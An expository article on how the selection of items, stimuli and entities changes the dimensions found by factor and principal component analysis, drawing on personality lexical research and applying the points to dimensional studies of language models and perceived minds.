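# How the choice of stimuli shapes conclusions from dimensional studies of AI behavior

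## What a dimensional study does and what it samples

A dimensional study summarizes many measurements by a few underlying dimensions. Psychologists developed the method to study people. They ask many people many questions about themselves, then use a statistical procedure to condense the answers into a handful of traits, such as extraversion. Researchers now use the same procedures to study artificial intelligence (AI). Some condense language models' scores on dozens of tests into one or a few capabilities. Others condense the models' answers to personality questionnaires into traits, or people's opinions of robots and chatbots into dimensions of perceived mind, such as agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel).

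Before a dimensional study can begin, the researcher has to choose its stimuli, meaning everything that will be presented or scored, such as questions, tests, robots and models. Because of how dimensions are calculated, a different set of stimuli can produce different dimensions, or more or fewer of them, even if the people and machines themselves haven't changed.

### From a table to correlations

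A dimensional study starts with a table. Each row is an entity, meaning something that people measure or judge, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a language model. Each column is an item, meaning a measured variable, such as an adjective, a questionnaire statement or a test. In an example from Goldberg and Velicer's *Principles of Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2006), 273 people respond to eight statements about smoking, four on its advantages and four on its drawbacks, so the table has 273 rows and eight columns.

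The researcher next computes the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives 28 correlations for eight items. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when entities with high scores on one item tend to have high scores on the other. In the smoking data, the correlations average about 0.38 between statements in the same group and about 0.15 between statements in different groups, so a patient reader could find the two groups by eye. Factor analysis finds such groups in tables too large to inspect this way.

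From this point on, the procedure uses only the correlations. *FactorFlow* (2026), which describes a software tool for factor analysis, points out that a researcher who has lost the raw data can still fit the model. So whatever changes the correlations changes the result, and the two obvious ways to change them are to use different columns or different rows.

### The common factor model

A factor is an unobserved variable that the researcher infers from the correlations among items. The idea is that the four statements on the advantages of smoking correlate because one underlying attitude affects all of them. A loading measures how strongly an item is related to a factor.

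For a single entity the model reads $x = \Lambda f + e$. Here $x$ is the entity's list of item scores, which the researcher has rescaled so that every item has mean 0 and variance 1. The list $f$ holds its standing on each factor, $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, and $e$ holds whatever the factors leave unexplained in each item. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the same equation for AI, with a model's test scores as $x$ and its capabilities as $f$. Taken over all entities, the equation implies a particular form for the correlations:

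$$R = \Lambda \Phi \Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

$R$ is the matrix of correlations among the items. $\Lambda$ (lambda) is the table of loadings, with a row for each item and a column for each factor, and $\Lambda^{\top}$ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. $\Phi$ (phi) holds the correlations among the factors. $\Psi$ (psi) holds each item's unique variance on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Those zeros reflect the main assumption, which is that the unexplained parts of two items are unrelated to each other and to the factors, so two different items can correlate only through factors.

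Suppose three items load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor. The model implies that the correlation between any two items is the product of their loadings (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). The share of each item's variance that the factor explains is the square of its loading (0.64, 0.49 and 0.36), and the rest is unique variance (0.36, 0.51 and 0.64). In a real study, the researcher starts with the observed correlations and searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing them.

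Unique variance is only partly noise. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, divide it into random error and specific variance, which is systematic but belongs to a single item. If exactly one test in a set for language models requires reading chess notation, that skill may be real and differ a great deal between models, but the analysis will still count it as unique variance because no other test shares it. Adding a few more chess tests can turn the same skill into a factor, so the factors a study finds depend on its items as well as on the entities it measures. Goldberg and Velicer put the minimum at three items per factor and advise at least six.

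### Principal components

Many studies that report factors actually computed principal components. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of their total variance as possible. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, in units of one standardized item's variance, so the eigenvalues of eight items add up to 8. In the smoking example, the first two eigenvalues are 2.79 and 1.55, and the other six are below 0.9. The first two components therefore account for 54% of the total variance.

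Factor analysis rests on a definite statistical model, while principal component analysis does not need one. *A unified framework of principal component analysis and factor analysis* (2024) calls this a major distinction between them. Computationally, the two methods differ in the diagonal of the correlation matrix. Principal component analysis uses diagonal entries of 1, the whole variance of each item. Factor analysis replaces each 1 with the item's communality, the share of its variance that it has in common with the factors. Components therefore include some unique variance, and their loadings tend to be too high. In the smoking example, the component loadings for the first and fifth statements multiply out to a correlation of 0.63, while the observed correlation is 0.51.

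Researchers disagree about how much the choice between component analysis and factor analysis matters. Goldberg and Velicer think it makes little difference with well-structured data, though they concede that the results differ more when there are few items per factor and the loadings are low. Preacher and MacCallum object that a component mixes common variance with error, which makes it risky to interpret as an underlying trait. Still, both pairs expect similar results when the items share most of their variance. Kearns applies the objection to AI tests, arguing that component analysis amounts to a factor model with the error term set to zero, so any quirk of phrasing or answer format in one test affects the estimate of capability.

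### Rotation and names

With two or more factors, the loadings are not unique. If each item is a point and each factor is an axis, rotating the axes changes the items' coordinates without moving the points. Infinitely many loading tables therefore reproduce the correlations equally well, so a researcher cannot use the data to choose among them.

Researchers usually pick the rotation that comes closest to "simple structure", in which each item loads highly on one factor and close to zero on the others. Varimax, the most common method, is orthogonal, meaning that it keeps the factors uncorrelated. Oblique methods let the factors correlate, and $\Phi$ contains those correlations. Preacher and MacCallum favor oblique rotation because, even if the factors are unrelated, the solution will look much like an orthogonal one. Goldberg and Velicer still prefer uncorrelated factors for the broadest traits.

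In the smoking example, the first statement has loadings of 0.65 and 0.41 before rotation and 0.18 and 0.75 after varimax. Its communality is 0.59 either way. Before rotation, all eight statements load positively on the first component, between about 0.4 and 0.7, which looks like a general factor (one factor on which nearly all items load in the same direction). After rotation, there are two factors, one for advantages and one for drawbacks. Both descriptions fit the same correlations, so whether a study reports "one general dimension" or "two distinct dimensions" may depend partly on the choice of rotation.

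The last step is to name the factors. No formula does this, so the researcher reads the items with the highest loadings and looks for a word that covers them. Preacher and MacCallum retell a story that J. Scott Armstrong published in 1967 about a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, who measures 63 metal boxes in eleven ways. Swift gets three components and names them compactness, intensity and shortness, but "intensity" combines density and cost per pound, which have little to do with each other. A name can also imply more than the items support. Goldberg and Velicer describe the first component as a measure of whatever the variables in the analysis have most in common, which is a much more modest description than "general intelligence".

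### How many factors to keep

A researcher can extract as many components as there are items, but that simplifies nothing, so the extraction has to stop somewhere. The oldest rule in wide use keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should account for at least as much variance as a single item. This rule is the default in some major statistical packages, but it works badly. According to Goldberg and Velicer, the number of eigenvalues above 1 is usually between a quarter and a third of the number of items, whatever the real structure. The rule would keep 24 components for 100 adjectives that Goldberg had picked to mark five personality factors. It can also keep too few. It gave Swift three components for eleven measurements that all derive from five basic quantities.

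A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the researcher keeps those before the last sharp drop. Preacher and MacCallum cite studies in which this method gave the right number of factors most of the time. But Goldberg and Velicer think different readers of the plot for those 100 adjectives could settle on 2, 5, 7, 8, 10 or 16 factors.

Parallel analysis replaces judgment by eye with a comparison to random data. Unrelated items correlate a little by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1. The researcher therefore generates many tables of random numbers (a hundred, in the version that *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes), each with as many rows and columns as the real one, and computes their eigenvalues. The first real eigenvalue must exceed the average of the random tables' first eigenvalues, or their 95th percentile in a stricter version. The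 researcher then tests the second eigenvalue in the same way, and continues until one fails. In the smoking example, two components pass. Simulations have found parallel analysis to be among the most accurate rules, but the choice is still hard. *How Many Factors to Retain in Exploratory Factor Analysis?* (2025), an overview of the many available criteria, warns against relying on overly simple heuristics.

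All these rules start from whatever columns the researcher has chosen. Parallel analysis guards against flukes that come from having too few rows, but not against a lopsided choice of items. If a researcher enters one question in four wordings, the four columns will correlate strongly, and parallel analysis may well keep a factor for them, correctly by its own criterion, because the correlation is stronger than chance would produce.

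### Comparing two sets of loadings

Suppose two studies use the same items and each finds a factor that it names "sociability". To check whether the factors match, researchers often compute Tucker's congruence coefficient. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, trace it to work by Cyril Burt and Ledyard Tucker around 1950. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the loadings of item $i$ in the two studies, then

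$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \, \sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of loadings, so it equals 1 when the lists are proportional. Proposed cut-offs range from 0.80 to 0.95, and Lovik and colleagues report general agreement only that factors with a value below 0.80 do not match. Under one widely used guideline, 0.85 to 0.94 means fair similarity and anything above 0.95 means equality.

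The congruence coefficient can easily be high when all loadings are positive. If three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one study and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in another, the order is reversed, but the coefficient is still 0.97. This is a particular problem for general factors, on which nearly every item loads positively by definition. The formula also pairs the loadings of the same item in both studies, so congruence can show that a factor reappears with new people or new entities, but it can't be computed between two studies that share no items.

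### Items, entities and raters

Any dimensional study draws on three samples: the items, the entities, and the people or test runs that supply the scores. In much personality research people rate themselves, so the last two samples are the same, but in research on AI they are separate.

| Kind of study | Entities (rows) | Items (columns) | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human personality | People | Adjectives or statements | The same people, or others who know them |
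| AI capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) | Test runs |
| AI traits | Language models | Questionnaire statements or features of behavior | Test runs, sometimes with graders |
| Perceived minds | People, animals, robots, chatbots | Mental capacities, such as feeling pain | Human raters |

The studies in this table use AI in two ways. In studies of capabilities and traits, researchers measure the models, and a factor is supposed to describe how models differ. In studies of perceived minds, people judge the machines, so a factor describes a pattern in human judgment. For example, a finding that people see little capacity for pain in robots describes how people judged the particular robots they saw.

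Researchers routinely ask whether the same dimensions would appear with other raters, but seldom whether they would appear with other entities or other items. The psychologist Egon Brunswik complained of this "double standard" decades ago. As a 2022 essay from the Brunswik Society summarizes his complaint, psychologists scrutinize how they sample their subjects, then "cheerfully generalize" to situations they never sampled. Goldberg and Velicer notice the same habit in factor analysis. Proponents of rival personality models with quite different numbers of narrow traits have all claimed robustness across samples of people, "although not of course across differing selections of variables". Goldberg and Velicer call the selection of variables by far the most important decision in any investigation. Before they trust a structure, they want to see it hold up with at least somewhat different items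 as well as different people.

When the entities are language models, one difficulty is sample size. Goldberg and Velicer report that when loadings are around 0.60, sample loadings typically differ from their true values by about 0.15 with 50 entities and 0.03 with 1,000. Running the same model more times does not reduce this error, because repeated runs do not add entities. Kearns raises a more basic doubt about whether language models form a population at all. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, the set of models changes quickly, and size drives performance on most tasks in a way that has no human counterpart.

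### One robot for all robots

Stimulus sampling means using several instances of a category, so that a conclusion can extend beyond the ones in the study. Suppose a researcher shows 2,000 people a photograph of one robot, which is white, child-sized and wide-eyed, and a photograph of one dog, and asks how much pain each can feel. The answers give a precise estimate of how people see this robot, but the study has a sample of only one robot, and adding more people would not change that. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, make this argument about experiments in which one man and one woman represent their sexes. They stress that using one instance also confounds its features with the category, so the researcher cannot tell whether people responded to a robot or to large eyes. Choosing a very typical robot does not solve the problem, because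 the example that first comes to mind may be closer to an ideal of the category than to its average member. Wells and Windschitl suggest exposing the problem by replacing the name of the category with the name of the instance. "People think robots feel less pain than dogs" then becomes "people think Robbie feels less pain than Rex", which is too narrow a finding to support a theory of how people perceive minds.

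## How the choice of items adds, splits and removes factors

A study may fail to detect an ability at all if it includes only one item for it, such as a single chess test among tests for language models, even if that item measures the ability well. By contrast, a study that shows people only one robot still provides some information about that robot.

### A worked example

Suppose that arithmetic ability and verbal ability correlate at 0.4, and that every test loads 0.8 on its own ability. Two tests of the same ability then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An arithmetic test and a verbal test correlate at 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256, because they are related only through the correlation between the abilities. In the table below, only the number of tests of each kind changes. The last column applies the rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1.

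| Arithmetic tests | Verbal tests | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.05 | 1.51 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.25 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.68 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.10 | 1.74 | 2 |

With three arithmetic tests and three verbal tests, the researcher finds two abilities. With five arithmetic tests and one verbal test, the researcher finds only one and might well call it general. Adding two more verbal tests restores the second factor. Parallel analysis would give the same results in a large sample, where random data produce eigenvalues only slightly above 1.

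With $n$ tests of each kind, the second eigenvalue is $0.36 + 0.384n$, so a researcher can make it as large as they like by adding tests. Adding tests can also split a factor. Suppose two abilities correlate 0.9, as mental and written arithmetic might. With three tests of each, the second eigenvalue is 0.55, and the researcher reports one ability. With twenty tests of each, it is 1.64, which would pass parallel analysis with 1,000 people, and the researcher reports two. The abilities are equally close in both studies, but the longer battery has enough tests to tell them apart.

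### Lone items and near-copies

When there are five arithmetic tests and one verbal test, a model with a single factor fits perfectly. With loadings of 0.8 for each arithmetic test and 0.32 for the verbal test, the model reproduces the correlations between arithmetic tests (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and between each arithmetic test and the verbal test (0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256), which leaves no correlation for a second factor to explain. This solution treats about 90% of the verbal test's variance as unique, even though verbal ability accounts for 64% of it. A good verbal test therefore looks like a poor arithmetic test, and a researcher who removes weak items would probably remove it.

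In *Preliminary Scales for ICD-11 Personality Disorder*, a study of questionnaires for an international diagnostic system, the trait items did not form the five factors that the researchers expected. The researchers suspect this was partly because they had "over-culled" the items to keep the questionnaire short. With too few items for each narrow component, the components may have merged into fewer, broader ones.

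The opposite problem arises when several items are nearly the same. If six questionnaire statements each load 0.5 on one trait, for example, any two correlate 0.25. The eigenvalues are 2.25 and then 0.75 five times, so counting those above 1 gives one factor. Suppose the researcher adds two rewordings of the sixth statement, and the three versions correlate 0.9 with one another. The first two eigenvalues become 3.45 and 1.35, and a second factor appears. It reflects whatever is peculiar to that statement, perhaps an unusual phrase. The effect is weaker when the original items have more in common. If the six statements had loaded 0.8 on the trait, the same rewordings would have produced a second eigenvalue of only 0.67.

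Statistically, these rewordings resemble the two verbal tests that brought back a factor for a real ability, because in both cases a few items share something that the others lack. Researchers have to read the items to find out whether they share an ability or a phrase.

### One set of ratings, four selections of words

Personality psychologists met this problem on a much larger scale. Their best-known model, the Big Five, describes people by extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect (or, in some versions, openness to experience). Rival models have three, six or seven factors. Saucier (1997), in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, tested how much of this disagreement could come from the words each team chose to include.

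Saucier started with a catalog of about 18,000 English words for people and removed the obscure, slangy and ambiguous ones. Students and local residents then rated how often people use the remaining words, and Saucier kept 500 of the most familiar. Fifteen graduate students sorted these into dispositions (such as "creative" and "stubborn"), temporary states ("happy", "exhausted"), social evaluations ("admirable", "wonderful") and physical appearance ("tall", "skinny"). Most sorters classed 89 words as dispositions and 183 as social evaluations, so familiar English has more words for judging people than for describing their lasting tendencies.

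Next, 700 adults in a city in the western United States rated themselves on all 500 words, and 201 students each rated someone they knew. Saucier analyzed these ratings with four selections of words: all 500, all but 45 physical terms, 252 words that can refer to dispositions, and 239 words for dispositions and states. Any difference between the four results had to come from the choice of words, because the people and their ratings were the same.

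For each selection, Saucier extracted two to ten principal components and measured their stability in two ways. The first was the correlation between factor scores from random halves of the words, and the second was Tucker's congruence coefficient between self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings. The table gives the averages of the two measures for some of the solutions.

| Selection of words | 3 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors | 7 factors | 8 factors |
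|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | .80 | .68 | .70 | .72 | .63 |
| 455 without physical terms | .75 | .69 | .70 | .69 | .63 |
| 252 dispositions, broadly defined | .77 | .68 | .67 | .60 | .64 |
| 239 dispositions and states | .77 | .72 | .65 | .63 | .56 |

Stability drops after seven factors in the two wide selections and after five in the selection of dispositions and states. Saucier concludes that five factors suit disposition words and seven suit wider selections. The contrast is clearest between the first and last rows. In the third row, six factors are almost as stable as five, so the case for exactly five is weaker there.

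The two additional factors reflect the kinds of words that the wider selections included. The sixth was attractiveness, with words such as "beautiful", "sexy" and "glamorous". The seventh consisted mostly of insults, including "evil", "good-for-nothing" and "corrupt". "Homeless" and "blind" also loaded on it, which led Saucier to suggest that its words have rarity in common more than wickedness. Hardly anyone chooses these words as self-descriptions, so most answers fall at the low end of the scale, and items with similarly skewed answers tend to correlate. Saucier found this factor in both self-ratings and ratings of acquaintances after standardizing each person's answers to remove differences in how people use the rating scale. Without that step, it appeared only in the ratings of acquaintances.

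Three broad factors appeared under every selection of words. They contrast confident, assertive people with shy ones, kind people with selfish ones, and dependable people with reckless ones. Saucier correlated the factor scores that the same people received under different selections. In solutions with two or three factors, the average correlation was at least .95 in both samples. Some of this agreement arises because the selections overlap. The 455 words, for example, are 91% of the 500. But solutions with more factors came from the same overlapping selections and agreed less. In Saucier's review of earlier studies in nine languages, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness also appeared in all nine, whatever words the researchers had selected.

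Factors that are stable across sets of words may still differ across samples. The average congruence between self-ratings and ratings of acquaintances was .70 to .76 for three factors, below the .80 minimum that Lovik and colleagues give for a match. The acquaintance sample was small, which may explain part of the shortfall. Using only a few broad factors also makes the results less sensitive to the choice of words, but it leaves out more of how people differ.

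### Thirty factors in the same words

Saucier also tried parallel analysis, which suggested as many as 30 factors. A number this high is plausible for a long word list. A random table with 700 rows and 500 columns has a largest eigenvalue of about 3.4, so a real component can exceed that value while accounting for less than 1% of the variance in 500 words. In a list that long, even a narrow topic such as body height has enough near-synonyms to form a factor. Saucier set the result aside as a possible estimate of the number of narrow factors, which were not the subject of the study.

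More than two decades later, Saucier, Iurino and Thalmayer (2020), in *Comparing predictive validity in a community sample*, returned to the same 700 self-ratings to look for those narrow factors. Parallel analysis gave 30 factors for the standardized answers and 23 for the raw ones. They then reduced the number until every factor had at least three words with sizable loadings and a meaning they could recognize. This left between 13 and 30 factors, depending on the rotation and standardization. They chose two models, with 28 and 23 factors, because these were robust for their size.

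Saucier and colleagues then compared the 28 factors with a 20-factor model from narrower lists of trait words. Nine or ten of the 28 could hardly have come from the narrower lists, which lack the necessary words, including one factor that contrasts "slender" with "chubby" and another that contrasts "overworked" with "unemployed". Thrift, guilelessness, prejudice and reflectiveness had factors in the 20-factor model but not among the 28. The 28 came from a longer list, but its words were chosen for familiarity, and the 500 most familiar adjectives include hardly any for these four topics.

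A factor can also disappear when researchers add words. Some earlier studies had found a factor of "positive valence", with words such as "outstanding" and "impressive". The 500 adjectives included 14 words from this factor, but the factor did not appear. Nine loaded most strongly on intellect and five on attractiveness. Saucier argues that positive valence was a blend of these two factors, and that some of the earlier lists had too few words for either one to make this visible.

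### Item lists that researchers inherited

Researchers often reuse a list of items from an earlier study, along with any peculiarities in it. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, describe how one late decision by the psychologist Raymond Cattell affected the Big Five for decades.

In the 1940s Cattell condensed a dictionary-based list of trait words into 35 rating scales. Late in this process, the list still included ratings of intelligence, which defined the second-largest factor. Cattell then replaced them with an intelligence test, assuming that rated and tested intelligence are the same. Later researchers used the 35 scales but dropped the test, so their data contained no direct measure of intelligence. The fifth factor formed around what remained, such as "cultured" versus "boorish" and "polished" versus "crude",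 and they named it Culture. Peabody and Goldberg call this interpretation "a historical accident". In studies that restored ratings of intelligence, the fifth factor was mainly about intellect, and the ratings of refinement tended to load more strongly on conscientiousness.

The dispute over whether the fifth factor is intellect or openness to experience has a similar source. Peabody and Goldberg distinguish expressive intelligence, as in "curious" and "imaginative", from controlled intelligence, as in "perceptive" and "reflective". If a researcher includes mostly expressive items, openness is a natural name for the factor. When both kinds are included, openness is a separate factor only if they load on different factors, but they loaded on the same one in 14 of the 16 relevant data sets. Saucier's review of studies in six European languages fits this account. The German, Czech and English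 studies included many words for abilities and found a clear intellect factor. The Dutch, Italian and Hungarian studies included few, and their fifth factors were about rebelliousness, unconventionality and integrity. Language and word selection varied together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Cattell's list also gave some traits far more scales than others. Peabody and Goldberg compared it with their own 57 scales, which they had chosen to represent common English trait words. With the same proportions as their set, Cattell's list would have had about seven scales for conscientiousness and two for emotional stability. It had two for conscientiousness and six for emotional stability. In eight data sets with Cattell's scales, the emotional stability factor accounted for an average of 12% of the variance and conscientiousness for 8%. In the most comparable data from the 57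 scales, which also included ratings of both liked and disliked people, emotional stability accounted for 4% and conscientiousness for 14%. The studies differed in other ways too (the older ones averaged the ratings of several judges), but the differences in factor size closely match those in the item counts.

In 1963, Warren Norman narrowed the list further, from 35 scales to 20, by keeping the four clearest markers of each of the five factors. Many later researchers used the same 20. Because Norman had removed the scales that lie between factors, later analyses of the 20 tended to find the same five clusters in the same places. These replications show that the clusters exist, but they provide little evidence about whether personality traits in general come in five clusters.

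Norman's scales have simple structure largely because Norman selected them for it. This also weakens a common argument for a particular rotation, since researchers often take simple structure as a sign that they have placed the axes correctly. Peabody and Goldberg's fuller list has a less simple structure. For example, "enthusiastic" loads 0.45 on the extraversion factor and 0.48 on agreeableness, and "cheerful" loads 0.38 and 0.56. Of their 57 scales, 40 belong mainly to the three largest factors, and the loadings of these 40 change gradually from one scale to the next, like points around a circle.

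When items lie around a circle, a researcher can rotate the axes to any of several reasonable positions and create simple structure there by discarding the items that fall between the axes. In Peabody and Goldberg's example, Norman kept counterparts of "sociable" and "talkative" as markers of extraversion and dropped scales such as "warm" and "flexible", which fell between extraversion and agreeableness. If he had placed the axes slightly differently, he would have kept "warm" and "flexible" as markers of agreeableness and dropped "sociable" and "talkative". A researcher who used only the items on one of these lists could not discover the other position.

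Simple structure does not come purely from how items are selected. In the same 57 scales, intellect and emotional stability came closer to forming separate clusters. But Hofstee, de Raad and Goldberg (1992) also argue that trait words do not fit simple-structure models perfectly, which they see as why psychologists ask whose Big Five is the real one. Tucker (1954) had already concluded in *The Objective Definition of Simple Structure in Linear Factor Analysis* that an objective definition of simple structure depends on both the study's design and mathematical criteria.

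### The dictionary as a population of items

If items determine factors, a researcher needs a reason for choosing some items over others. The main answer in personality research is the lexical approach, which takes the items from a dictionary. It rests on the hypothesis that people tend to create words for the differences between them that matter most, and that they create more words for the more important differences.

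The approach gives researchers a finite population to sample from, the commonly used single words of a language. Saucier points out that the number of possible questionnaire statements is practically infinite, so nobody can show that a set of statements represents them all. Another team can also repeat the sampling of words. When Saucier had students and local residents rate the words' familiarity separately, more than 80% of the words in one group's top 500 were also in the other's. The words also come from many generations of speakers and not from a theorist. Peabody and Goldberg quote the philosopher J. L. Austin, who thought that distinctions with such a history were likely to be sounder than any "you or I are likely to think up in our arm-chairs".

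The second part of the hypothesis affects how to interpret the size of a factor. Suppose a language has twenty common words for kindness and three for thrift. Kindness will produce a much larger factor, for the same reason that adding verbal tests enlarged the verbal factor in the worked example. Someone who accepts the hypothesis will consider this correct, because they think the number of words reflects how much speakers care about each trait, while someone who rejects it will consider it an accident of vocabulary. The lexical approach therefore makes the choice of items less arbitrary only for a researcher who wants to know which differences people find worth naming. For example, few English trait words refer directly to emotional stability, and it has only four of Peabody and Goldberg's 57 scales, even though anxiety and depression are important topics in psychology.

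A researcher who starts from a dictionary still has to decide which words to include. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert, who compiled the classic English list in 1936, considered stable traits the most relevant to personality and put evaluations and temporary states in separate columns. Most later researchers excluded those columns, but Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller included them and in 1987 reported a "Big Seven". Five of the factors roughly resembled the Big Five, and the other two were positive valence and negative valence, which included words such as "evil" and "vicious".

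Tellegen and Waller had a principled reason for the wider selection, but Saucier identifies a flaw in their sampling. They divided a dictionary into 25-page sections, picked seven or eight pages at random from each, and took the first suitable adjective on each page. Every page therefore had about the same chance of contributing a word, but the familiar words for people cluster on a few pages, especially among words that begin with "self-", "un-", "well-" and a few other prefixes, while many pages have none. As a result, page sampling misses many common words and collects rare ones such as "tenebrous" and "rhadamanthine". Spanish and Hebrew studies used a similar method, and only three factors clearly replicated across all three languages. Saucier warns against attributing the differences to culture before ruling out the sampling method as the cause.

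The psychologist Jack Block also objected to the Big Five, stressing in 1995 that a different set of variables can produce a different factor structure. He complained that enthusiasts for five factors were ignoring dimensions, such as introspectiveness, narcissism and forcefulness, that other personality inventories contain and five-factor inventories cannot recover. In *What Is Beyond the Big Five?*, Saucier and Goldberg (1998) concede the general point, noting that variables excluded from an analysis "are unlikely to be well represented by the factors".

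To find out what the Big Five omits, Saucier and Goldberg assembled 53 clusters of adjectives from students' ratings. They found some by removing everything the Big Five could predict and grouping what was left, and they thought up others themselves. They then tested the clusters on 694 adults, looking for those that were reliable but nearly unrelated to the Big Five. The clearest cases were height, girth, religiousness, employment status, youthfulness and negative valence. None of these is among Block's three examples, and several fall outside personality as most psychologists define it. Religiousness is harder to dismiss, since English has many common words for it and many people would mention it when describing a friend. The search could only find dimensions that adjectives express, so it would have missed a trait that people usually describe in whole sentences.

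### Five, six or seven

The case for six factors began with lexical studies in Hungarian, Italian and French, which found a sixth factor that contrasts honest and modest people with greedy and conceited ones. In 2004 Michael Ashton and colleagues reported much the same six factors in seven languages, including Dutch, German, Polish and Korean. Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, notes that this synthesis was limited to studies that already showed the six-factor pattern, and that it relied on narrow selections of words that left out most evaluations and temporary states.

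Saucier therefore turned to eight studies with wide selections of words, in Chinese, English, Filipino, Greek, Hebrew, Spanish and Turkish. One of them used the 455 nonphysical adjectives from 1997. The studies had different words and participants, so Saucier could not calculate congruence coefficients. Saucier took lists of marker words for each rival model and looked for them among the strongest words on the seven factors in each study. Saucier then counted two kinds of failure: factors whose markers appeared nowhere, and markers that appeared on a different factor from most of the other markers for the same factor in the model.

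The six-factor model did best. On average, 6% of its factors were missing, compared with 18% for the Big Five and 31% for the Big Seven. Of its marker words, 14% were on the wrong factor, compared with 25% for the Big Five. However, each study had seven factors, so a five-factor model necessarily left two over. If those two count as fragments of the original five, the Big Five's error rate falls to 15%, and it is clearly worse only in how many of its factors were missing. The results are stronger evidence against the Big Seven, which did poorly outside the study in which it originated even though the other studies also had seven factors and used the kind of wide selection of words that had produced it.

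Saucier also looked for the structure that the eight studies had in common, without assuming any of the older models, and again found six factors. Four of them correlated between .80 and .88 with their counterparts from the narrow selections, but the other two correlated only .55 and .57. Negative valence, with words such as "cruel" and "corrupt", replaced honesty. A factor closer to sadness and fear replaced emotionality, which includes sentimentality and a lack of courage. Saucier regards the two sets as variants of a single "Big Six". On that reading, the choice of words changed the content of two of the six factors but not the number of factors.

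Saucier also tested which model better predicted 12 measures of health and behavior in 440 American adults, including depression, phobias, smoking and lawbreaking. The six factors from the wide selections explained 12.1% of the variance on average, compared with 8.2% for the Big Five. The six-factor model had an extra predictor and a slightly longer questionnaire, so it was likely to do somewhat better anyway. But most of the gain came from the same two factors that differ between narrow and wide selections. Negative valence was the strongest predictor of lawbreaking and compulsive drinking, even though many researchers had left out such words because they feared these would measure only a tendency to give extreme answers. The factor of sadness and fear best predicted depression, phobias and a history of mental illness. Only six words had marked it repeatedly across the eight studies, compared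 with 15 for originality and talent, so the number of words for a trait was a poor guide to how much the trait could predict.

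## How the choice of entities changes the correlations

Even with the same items, choosing different entities can produce different factors. Combining unlike groups in one sample usually raises the correlations among items, while sampling from a narrow range of entities usually lowers them. In simple cases, a researcher can calculate the size of either effect with a few lines of algebra.

### Mixing unlike groups

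Suppose that arithmetic ability and verbal ability are unrelated among eight-year-olds and also among adults, but that adults score higher on both. Let the two groups be of equal size, let each ability have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and let the groups differ by $d$ on both. Each group's mean then lies $d/2$ from the overall mean. This adds $d^2/4$ to the variance of each ability and the same amount to their covariance, so the correlation in the combined sample is

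$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

At $d = 2$ the correlation is 0.5, and at $d = 4$ it is 0.8. A scatterplot would show two round clouds, and the correlation would come entirely from the gap between them.

The table below gives the consequences for three arithmetic tests and three verbal tests, each loading 0.8 on its own ability within each group.

| Group difference $d$ | Correlation between abilities | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Eigenvalues above 1 |
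|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.79 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.73 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 4.48 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4.96 | 0.64 | 1 |

If the groups are four standard deviations apart, the researcher would report one general ability that accounts for 83% of the variance, even though each group separately has two unrelated and equally important abilities. Samples that combine very small and very large language models, or people and inert objects, can produce the same effect.

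If the abilities already correlate $r_w$ within each group, the numerator becomes $r_w + d^2/4$. If the groups differ in size and one makes up a share $p$ of the sample, $p(1-p)d^2$ replaces $d^2/4$. A group that makes up a tenth of the sample but lies four standard deviations from the rest raises a correlation from 0 to 0.59. Mixing groups can also reverse a correlation. If two items correlate 0.5 within each of two equal groups, but one group is two standard deviations higher on the first item and two lower on the second, the combined correlation is −0.25.

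These correlations are all real. In a population of children and adults, people who are good at arithmetic do tend to have larger vocabularies. But this doesn't show that the two abilities are correlated among adults.

### Narrowing the range

Now suppose that two items correlate $r$ in a wide population and that a researcher samples from a narrower range of the first item. If $u$ is the item's standard deviation in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the population, the correlation in the sample is

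$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.8 between two items falls to about 0.55 when the selection of entities halves the standard deviation of one item, assuming that the items are related by a straight line with equal scatter along it. Selection narrows the range of the data along the line but leaves the scatter unchanged, so the scatter makes up a larger share of the remaining variation.

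The same formula works for a sample that is more spread out than the population. If a researcher doubles the standard deviation of the first item by looking for clear-cut cases, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.76.

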